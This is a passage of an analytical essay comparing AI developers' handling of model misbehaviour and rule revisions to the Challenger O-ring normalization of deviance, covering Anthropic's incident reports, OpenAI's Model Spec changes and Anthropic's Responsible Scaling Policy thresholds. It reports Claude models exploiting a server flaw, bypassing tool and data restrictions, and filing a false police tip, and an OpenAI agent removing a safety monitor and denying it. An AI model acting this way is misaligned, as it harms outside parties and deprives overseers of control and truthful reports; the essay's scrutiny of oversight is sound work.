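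Interruptions can't fully replace approvals, because a user who interrupts may be too late to stop a deletion that they could have blocked by reviewing each action first. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds. And users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so some may have been more trusting from the start.

In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, which is another sign of growing trust. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have become more confident or set larger tasks, and Anthropic was also improving the product.

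None of this establishes that users are normalizing deviance. Someone who has watched an agent do 700 tasks well has good reason to trust it with another ordinary one, and the product offers the option to skip approvals. Users' responses after the agent oversteps would be better evidence. Users who go back to approving actions for a while are learning from the mistake, while those who see it delete files without permission several times and change nothing have started to accept behaviour they would once have rejected.

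### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is a good test case. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

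Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

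The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its report two days later. The police had received the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

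Anthropic had been searching its records for more serious incidents that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, described four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic identified the fourth, from January, only after it found an overlooked set of transcripts in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

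Anthropic also changed its safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action and alerts a person if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It probably would not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was supposed to have internet access. Like the instructions, the classifier dealt with dangers that people had already thought of.

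After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is very different from NASA's response to the first damaged O-ring. Anthropic treated the behaviour as a fault, stopped the activity that had exposed outsiders to it and told the agencies concerned. There is no sign that its staff had seen earlier false submissions and judged them tolerable. The episode looks much more like late detection of deviance than normalization.

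Anthropic calls the October behaviours "significantly less severe" than the earlier security incidents. The comparison is fair, and readers need it to judge how worried to be, but it could still help normalize deviance. If each new incident only has to be milder than the worst one so far, the worst one has become the standard. NASA's reviewers did something similar when they noted that new damage was consistent with previous flights.

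The condition for restoring internet access is also open to interpretation, because "reliably" could mean catching 80% of such behaviour or 99.9%. Anthropic would have good grounds to restore access if it planted known examples of misbehaviour in test runs and the monitor caught nearly all of them, meeting a threshold set beforehand. A few months without incidents while internet access was off would not show whether the monitor works. Anthropic also set conditients for resuming work during an earlier pause in some of its training, when it required reassigned teams to meet security exit criteria before returning to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

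### Signs that separate normalization from learning

Any organisation that uses complex technology has to make exceptions, and many turn out to be justified. Outsiders can rarely tell what the people who approved them were thinking, but they can check the records.

A good first check on an exception is when the developer wrote down why it was safe. If the developer did so before the next run, and also recorded what result would prove the reason wrong, the run can test that reason. A developer that writes the reason afterwards can choose one that fits the result. Thiokol could hardly have analysed the first erosion in advance, since nobody expected any. But its calculation of 0.090 inches was a prediction about later flights, and the ring that lost 0.171 inches contradicted it.

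The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had made a wrong prediction for the nozzle joint, managers should at least have suspected the similar analysis for the field joints, which connected the segments of the booster. Mulloy answered that they had traced the failure to the leak test on that nozzle and that field joints already had the higher-pressure test. This narrow explanation allowed managers to keep trusting the rest of the analysis, and a field joint failed on Challenger. An AI developer could make the same mistake by blaming each unauthorised action on one badly worded prompt, without asking whether the model would overstep under other prompts too.

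How problems get closed is also easy to check. Russell told the Commission that Thiokol normally closed a problem after engineers had corrected it and verified the correction. But the request to close the erosion problem came during a drive to clear problems open for six months or more. A developer that closes reports of misbehaviour because they are old, or because the same alarm has gone off many times, removes its most persistent faults from view. The Commission criticised NASA for tracking only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, which allowed major problems to drop out of the reporting system.

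Warnings can also be lost on their way to decision-makers. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included the finding that low temperature made gas more likely to get past the rings. By the time the subject reached NASA headquarters, the briefing had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Bob Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, believed that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He said so to his colleagues on the O-ring team, but "unfortunately, not to the right people." If a developer's safety staff object to an exception, their objection should appear in the document that the approver signs.

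These signs are easier to fake once people know that outsiders look for them. A developer can write a reason in advance that is too vague for any result to contradict. An exception with a numerical limit and an expiry date is harder to fake. If the coding agent's developer allows a rate of 3.5% for 30 days while it repairs a fault, anyone with access to the records can check on day 31 whether the rate has come down, the developer has restricted the agent, or somebody has signed another exception.

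## Revising a written specification to fit what models do

Instead of making an exception to a rule, a developer can rewrite the rule so that it permits the behaviour. Between September 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced at least five updates to its *Model Spec*. Some clearly improved the text, but outsiders can't easily rule out that others excused a model's failings.

### Target, test and promise

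OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, evaluates them against it and publishes it so that people know what to expect. These uses favour different revisions. A training target should describe better behaviour than the model currently shows, so the developer has a reason to raise it whenever the model meets it. A test needs stable wording, because scores from March and October are comparable only if the rules were the same in both months. A public promise should be true, and if the model's behaviour doesn't match it, the quickest fix for the developer is to weaken the promise.

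Suppose the specification for a coding agent says it must always ask before deleting a file it did not create, and the agent asks 90% of the time. The rule can stay as it is for training, and it should stay the same for testing, so that a later score of 94% would show that the agent had improved. But as a promise about what the agent does, the rule is false one time in ten. The developer could retrain the agent, tell users about the shortfall, or change "always" to "usually", which is the easiest of the three.

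When OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, it told users that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The Spec has been partly descriptive from the start, because the first draft reflected documentation the company already used, as well as work in progress for future models (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024).

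Some passages are promises about the company's own conduct. For example, OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT it will never use system messages (its standing instructions to a model) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. A model's failings could never justify weakening that promise, because only the company can break it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October 2026 text with the previous one and reports that the "red-line principles", which include this promise, are unchanged.

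A published specification also lets outsiders tell whether a response was intended and whether the company met its own standard. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz made this point about the first draft. To judge either, outsiders need the version in force when the model responded.

### How OpenAI keeps the Spec close to its models

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says the text could be anything from an honest account of what its models do today to an ideal for the distant future. The company usually aims "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", so that the text contains only what its models already do or what it has concrete plans to achieve soon.

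Applied strictly, this would exclude any rule that nobody knows how to teach within three months, but OpenAI doesn't seem to apply it that strictly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version has a new section on human oversight, under which models must not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI published this demanding rule a week after disclosing, according to Constantin, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

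OpenAI names four usual reasons for revising the text:

- The public reports confusing wording, unusual cases or bad behaviour.
- Staff notice problems during development and testing, such as a rule that two reasonable people read differently.
- The company changes a broader policy on safety or behaviour.
- Models gain new abilities, or the company launches new products.

Employees from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other OpenAI departments have contributed to the text. Dozens have written parts of it, and many more have commented on it. OpenAI has also consulted outsiders. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, for an earlier version, the company ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and that it made some changes as a result. But by OpenAI's account, final approval comes from within the company.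 *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing such documents.

The most contentious part of the process is what OpenAI does when training accidentally teaches a model to break the Spec. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec".

There is a good case for letting developers change either the model or the specification when the two conflict. Suppose a specification requires a model to refuse all questions about drug overdoses, but a newly trained model responds with first-aid advice and the number of a poison helpline. A developer that always corrected the model and never the text would make the model worse. Nobody can foresee every such case, for the same reason that people grading AI answers keep discovering new criteria. OpenAI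 argues that published rules constrain the company because any change to them has to be explicit. If staff could not edit the text, they would probably start to follow unwritten rules that outsiders couldn't read.

Retraining the model and editing the Spec both make the two agree, but editing is far easier. Retraining can take weeks and may damage other abilities, while an edit needs only a few sentences and some signatures. Some of the departments that discuss the Spec also have a reason to prefer the edit, because they want the next product to ship on time. The model's compliance score rises either way, so the score can't be used to detect a habit of choosing the easier remedy.

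A useful safeguard would be to ask whether the developer would have wanted the edit even if the model had obeyed the old rule. The edit in the overdose example passes this test, because refusing to give first-aid advice is harmful however reliably a model does it. The change from "always ask" to "usually ask" fails, because nobody would have proposed it for an agent that always asked. OpenAI's account of its process does not mention such a test.

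OpenAI says it wants the Spec to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", but it sets no limit on how much the text may change in a year. The three-month lead doesn't set one either, because a text that always stays slightly ahead of the models can end up almost anywhere, much as the coding agent's moving baseline did. The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI also trains its models towards the Spec. The risk of drift is greatest where that training keeps failing and the two can match only if OpenAI changes the text.

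### Four kinds of revision

A developer may revise a rule to fill a gap, clarify wording, correct a mistake or accept that models fall short of it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include two examples of filling gaps. In September 2025, after launching an agent that could act on websites, OpenAI added rules on agreed scope and side effects. In October 2025, it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania.

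That second addition came about three weeks after OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more reliably, so the model changed before the text did. This order isn't a problem in itself. Mental health experts had guided the model update, so the new behaviour had a justification besides the fact that the model already behaved that way.

OpenAI describes another change from October 2025 as a clarification. The revised Spec lets a model give some authority to instructions in material such as a project file, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a program, and a file in the project might tell anyone who edits the program to run the tests first. Although the change seems sensible, attackers can hide instructions in the same files. A true clarification changes no verdict that was clear under the old wording,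 which a reader could check by applying both versions to a set of cases.

The September 2025 update also replaced OpenAI's guidance on how to refuse with "safe completion", in which a model gives whatever help it safely can instead of simply refusing. OpenAI had begun training models this way a month earlier, with GPT-5. The edit passes the test from the overdose example, because an outright refusal withholds the harmless part of an answer even when the model refuses exactly as instructed.

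OpenAI has also deleted rules that its models no longer need. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, and OpenAI explained in March 2026 that newer models learn to do this anyway. In August it removed guidance for models that predate this kind of reasoning. A changelog entry might not show whether a rule was dropped because every model follows it unprompted or because no model follows it, and those are very different reasons.

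None of these release notes contains a clear case of a developer weakening a rule because its models keep breaking it. The closest candidate is from October 2026. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level, where nobody using the model could override it, to "user" level, where a user can explicitly switch it off.

There are innocent explanations for that change. For example, a user who works on disposable copies of files may not want an agent to report every deletion. Mowshowitz offers no evidence that OpenAI made the change because its agents were failing to control side effects. He regrets the change but relays an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The same revision tightened related rules. Models must now treat side effects as real, even in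 what looks like a simulation or test, unless explicitly told otherwise, and they must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

But the lack of a clear case is weak evidence that OpenAI has never accepted a shortfall, because changelogs often leave out why a rule changed. An outsider would want to know how often models broke a rule just before OpenAI relaxed it. OpenAI publishes compliance figures for each section of the Spec, which helps, but its public evaluation does not yet test agents, so the figures don't show how often agents break the rules on side effects.

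A developer's description of a change can also be misleading. In October 2026, OpenAI retired what its announcement called "most detailed style guidance" (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). Mowshowitz objects that the cuts included the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which he doesn't consider style guidance, though he adds that some of their content survives elsewhere.

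Sometimes the developer keeps the rule and changes the model. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini it had released less than a week earlier, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. On the day OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, it also updated GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to make the model less flattering, according to Releasebot.

### How much of a better score comes from the text

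Revising the specification makes it harder to measure whether models have improved. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's main public measure, a set of 596 prompts. Guo and Wolfe divided the Model Spec into 225 points that a model could get right or wrong, and wrote short conversations to test each one. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model fails if it writes three.

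The grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking. It receives the current Spec, the conversation and a note on what compliance means in that case. It then scores the response from 1 to 7 five times, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. The researchers checked the notes against responses that people had labelled as compliant or not.

| Model | Responses that complied with the Spec |
|---|---|
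| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These models are now old, but the method still illustrates the problem well. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some increase is expected because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-4o loses marks for breaking rules that did not exist when OpenAI built it. OpenAI calls this "a small effect" and attributes most of the improvement to better models. In February 2025, it similarly reported that some of the progress since the previous May might come from policy updates. OpenAI may well be right, but none of these posts includes a figure for the effect.

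An invented example shows how a developer could calculate it. An old model complies with the old text in 70% of cases. A year later, a new model complies with a new text in 85%, so compliance seems to have risen by 15 points. But the new model scores only 76% on the old text. Then

total change = (76 − 70) + (85 − 76) = 6 + 9.

Of the 15-point gain, six points come from changes in the model's behaviour and nine from changes to the specification's text. A developer that announced the full 15 points would be claiming more than twice the improvement measured under the old rules.

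The developer should also score the old model on the new text to see whether the nine-point gain is specific to the new model. If the old model scores 79%, the new text is easier for both models by the same amount, and the new model is 6 points better on either version. If the old model still scores 70%, the revision helped only the new model, which now appears to be 15 points better on the new text but only 6 points better on the old.

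OpenAI's published comparison scores every model on the current text. In the first case that would give the right answer, 6 points. In the second it would give 15, and readers couldn't tell how much of that came from rewriting the rules to fit the latest model. The 15 points might still be real progress, because the new text may contain rules for agents that the old one lacked, and the new model may follow them better. To find out, the developer would have to report separate scores for unchanged, changed and new rules.

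The average score can rise even if no model changes and nobody weakens a rule. Suppose 50 of 596 prompts test style, and a model passes 60% of those and 87% of the rest, for an overall score of 84.7%. If the developer then retires the style rules, the score rises to 87.0%. Retiring fussy style rules may be a good decision, but the extra 2.3 points don't reflect any improvement in the model.

With 596 prompts, the gap between 70% and 76% has a margin of random error of about 5 points either way, if the two results are treated as independent samples. Using the same prompts for both models would usually narrow that margin. GPT-5 Thinking's two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have graded its own mistakes too leniently.

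Outsiders could do part of this calculation. OpenAI keeps a public archive of every version of the Spec since February 2025, so outsiders could give the grader an old version. They would also need to rewrite the notes for rules that have changed and have access to the old model. Guo and Wolfe expect to keep changing the prompts as the Spec evolves, so future scores could differ because the model, the Spec or the prompts changed.

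### How Anthropic and Microsoft differ

Anthropic published the current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution's main audience is Claude itself, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. The constitution relies more on character and judgement, while the Spec relies more on rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October revision may have increased this difference, even though it reorganised the Spec around five values.

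A specification that relies on judgement needs fewer revisions, because it can apply to cases that its authors never imagined, but violations of it are also harder to recognise. If a constitution says that an agent should respect what the user would want, and the agent gradually takes more liberties, the developer can call each new liberty good judgement without changing the text. If the constitution instead required the agent to ask before deleting files, and the agent stopped asking, the developer would have to either admit a violation or edit the text. Anthropic can reduce this risk by keeping examples of how it expects Claude to act in difficult cases, and recording when those examples change.

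*Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document" and sought feedback on it from outside experts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In it, Anthropic says it also gets feedback from current models and hopes to develop more formal ways of doing so.

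Claude also affects how the constitution works in practice. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to write training examples and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train future models on both. If one version of Claude interprets a passage slightly too generously, the next may learn that interpretation from its training data. The standard applied in practice would then change without any revision for people to approve. Models also have some influence at OpenAI, where GPT-5 helped write the compliance prompts and grades the answers, although at least one researcher reviewed every prompt.

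Microsoft, by contrast, published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, before using it in training, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Because Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, it couldn't have adjusted the wording to make a trained model's compliance look better, though what existing models do easily could still have influenced it. It also means nobody knows how well the rules work. Models trained to fail a task whenever a rule gets in the way might give up far too often, which would be a good reason to revise the rule. The September draft at least gives outsiders a fixed text to compare with later versions. If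 Microsoft softens the requirement after training begins, it should publish how often its models broke the original and why the original was wrong.

### When a model comments on its own rules

In 2024, Mowshowitz asked whether a model trained on one version of a specification would improve the next version or lead it astray. The answer depends on what the model contributes. If it points out that two rules conflict, people can read both and check. If a model repeatedly misreads a passage, that is good evidence that the passage is unclear. Guo and Wolfe mention that their notes on compliance can also help show whether models interpret the Spec as OpenAI intended.

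A model's approval of its specification is weak evidence that the specification is right, because the developer trained the model to agree. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence for the document, but it wants to hear where Claude disagrees and says its decisions could change as a result.

Some invented numbers show why disagreement can be more informative. Suppose a tenth of a developer's rules are bad, and a model trained on them objects to 10% of the bad rules and 2% of the good ones. The probability that a rule is bad, given an objection, is

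(0.1 × 0.10) / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 36%.

If the model endorses the rule, the probability that the rule is bad falls only from 10% to about 9%. An objection is therefore worth investigating, even though the rule is still more likely to be good than bad.

This assumes that the model objects to bad rules more often than to good ones. Training may also reward an agent for finishing tasks, and such an agent could object to any rule that slows it down. If it objects to 10% of good restrictions as well, its objection is no evidence that a restriction is bad. The coding agent that oversteps in 4.0% of its actions might call the limit on its scope too narrow and give reasons that sound convincing. But the same training could have produced both the overstepping and the complaint, so the developer can't count them as two independent signs that the limit is wrong.

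Comments from a model can become pressure to change the specification. A model can produce fluent arguments for a change every time someone consults it, and no human reviewer could answer them all. Staff who think a model's preferences matter morally may also want to accommodate them. That could be a legitimate reason to change how the company treats the model, but it doesn't show that a safety rule is mistaken. People should judge each argument on its merits, regardless of how often the model repeats it.

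It would help to consult a model that wasn't trained on the specification. Opus was in roughly that position when it judged that OpenAI's change to the side-effects rule made no practical difference, because users could already do what the new text allows. Opus could be wrong, or share a bias with OpenAI's models, but anyone can check its reason by reading the two versions.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October text also says that GPT should flag disagreements with decisions people have made, and that it may consider what a person would want after more thought. But it must not treat its prediction of the person's eventual decision as a decision already made. Similar guidance applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including the Spec. A coding agent could therefore argue that its limit on scope is too strict, but it would have to keep to that limit until people changed it.

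## Release thresholds that move with the models already deployed

A developer can also revise the point at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has done this several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* ends with a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. The company has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

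The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It lists capability thresholds and the safeguards Anthropic plans to have at each one. Earlier versions grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes security controls against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous requests.

The timing of a revision matters in judging it. Moving a threshold has no immediate effect when no model is near it, but when a model is about to cross it, the move can spare the developer months of work on safeguards. A late change may still be right, but the developer has a strong motive to believe it is.

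### Early changes to triggers and security

The first version of the policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help, as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that these capabilities, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

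That reason would apply equally to any developer's model, which counts in its favour. But the changelog gives no evidence for the new belief and does not record how close any model was to the old trigger. Anthropic said that the models it then kept under weaker safeguards had not reached the thresholds for potential harm, but it was referring to the thresholds in the revised policy.

Version 2.0 also relaxed some testing rules that Anthropic had failed to meet, and outsiders know about these failures only because the company disclosed them. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. The old policy had also required a safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, between the models tested and the threshold. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that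 margin, and the new version required only informal estimates. The company argued that short deadlines had led its staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both arguments are plausible, though a delay of three days is a weak reason to double an interval.

The next change, on 14 May 2025, came closer to a release. The ASL-3 security standard had never required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government and have exceptional skills or resources. Version 2.2 widened this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat behind ASL-3 requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get it through a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's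 safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The separate threshold for AI research was based on the threat of sabotage by a model inside the company, which generally does not depend on theft.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the company was still trying to work out whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Releasing it under the stricter level was cautious, but Anthropic had narrowed that level the week before.

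The argument about insiders may well be correct, and it is specific enough for security experts to dispute. But the changelog cites no new evidence for it, so an outsider can reasonably wonder why Anthropic noticed the problem just before the standard first applied. A charitable explanation is that people read a rule most carefully when it is about to bind them.

### The rewrite of February 2026

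Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. It separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now one of the recommendations.

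The main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, give a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. They also note that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold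 without equivalent ones. But many readers took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

At least one model was near a threshold at the time. Under the old policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a higher threshold.

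Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it still did some of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required. METR later reviewed Anthropic's broader case that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. It agreed with the conclusion, based on later evidence that included its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because a small staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to remove the threshold instead of finding a better way to measure it.

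### How the threshold for automated research changed

Anthropic has revised this threshold more than any other. It is meant to warn of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that automates entry-level research, and AI that dramatically accelerates progress |
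| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, defined as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress |

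The April change followed questions from readers, and Anthropic said it did not significantly alter the policy. But the two possible readings of the February text were far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so, if labour and experiments matter equally,

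speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiments).

With no extra computing power for experiments, labour would have to become four to nine times as fast. By contrast, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. Cotra's assumptions are rough, but they suggest that Anthropic chose the much more demanding reading. METR found very low risk from Opus 4.6, so the choice probably exempted no dangerous model at the time, though METR's review did not cover the company's next, much more capable model.

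The July revision settled a different case, in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect an acceleration. That follows from the threshold's purpose. Still, researchers at such a company might depend heavily on AI for work they could no longer check themselves, including some of the research behind its risk assessments. Another part of the policy would have to address that danger.

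The baseline has also changed. The February version compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, while the current one compares it with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions". If a measure of capability normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate fits two years of normal progress into one, so the measure grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

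Unlike a moving average, this baseline should not rise when AI itself speeds up progress. But Anthropic must decide which years had no significant help from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was fairly confident in August that a speed-up in 2025 had come from other factors. Counting a fast period as unassisted would raise the threshold. For example, if the best unassisted rate were a factor of 12 a year instead of 9, progress would have to reach a factor of 144 a year to count as doubled.

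A model was clearly near the threshold in July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The latest revision had taken effect one week before that date. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

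The margin had probably disappeared by autumn. AP (2026) reported that a second METR study found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy covers doublings that the company expects as well as those it observes, which is sensible because a faster trend shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished.

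The declaration is good evidence against the view that Anthropic moves a threshold whenever a model approaches it. However, outsiders can't check how the company made its decision. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that it has significantly redacted. It promises to delay development as needed only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. A developer can therefore weaken a threshold without moving it, by requiring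 less of itself when a model crosses it.

### Who may change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. These rules make it hard to revise the policy secretly, but Anthropic can still change it without giving advance notice or disclosing how close its models are to a threshold it wants to move.

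Anthropic has a stricter rule for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals. It says it will try not to make those goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The rule still allows it to change goals that turn out to be mistaken. In its log of changes, for instance, Anthropic reports doubts that isolated computer networks are feasible within one or two years, but it still plans to finish the first phase before deciding. It would be useful for the company to make a similar promise not to raise a capability threshold simply because a model is about to cross it.

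Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used this power and argues that it should next time.

### When competitors set the standard

A developer may also base the risk it accepts on other companies' models. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, such as a world without AI or with only older models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues consider this measure generally sensible, but they worry about companies that use competitors' current models as the baseline. They found at least six companies whose policies did so, explicitly or implicitly, in October 2025.

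| Company | How its policy used the comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust security if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
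| Meta | Treated a model as "critical" only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The reasoning is that if criminals can get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company that refuses the same help would lose customers and spend money, and might not make anyone safer. OpenAI added that it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, would keep them more protective than the other developer's, and would announce the change.

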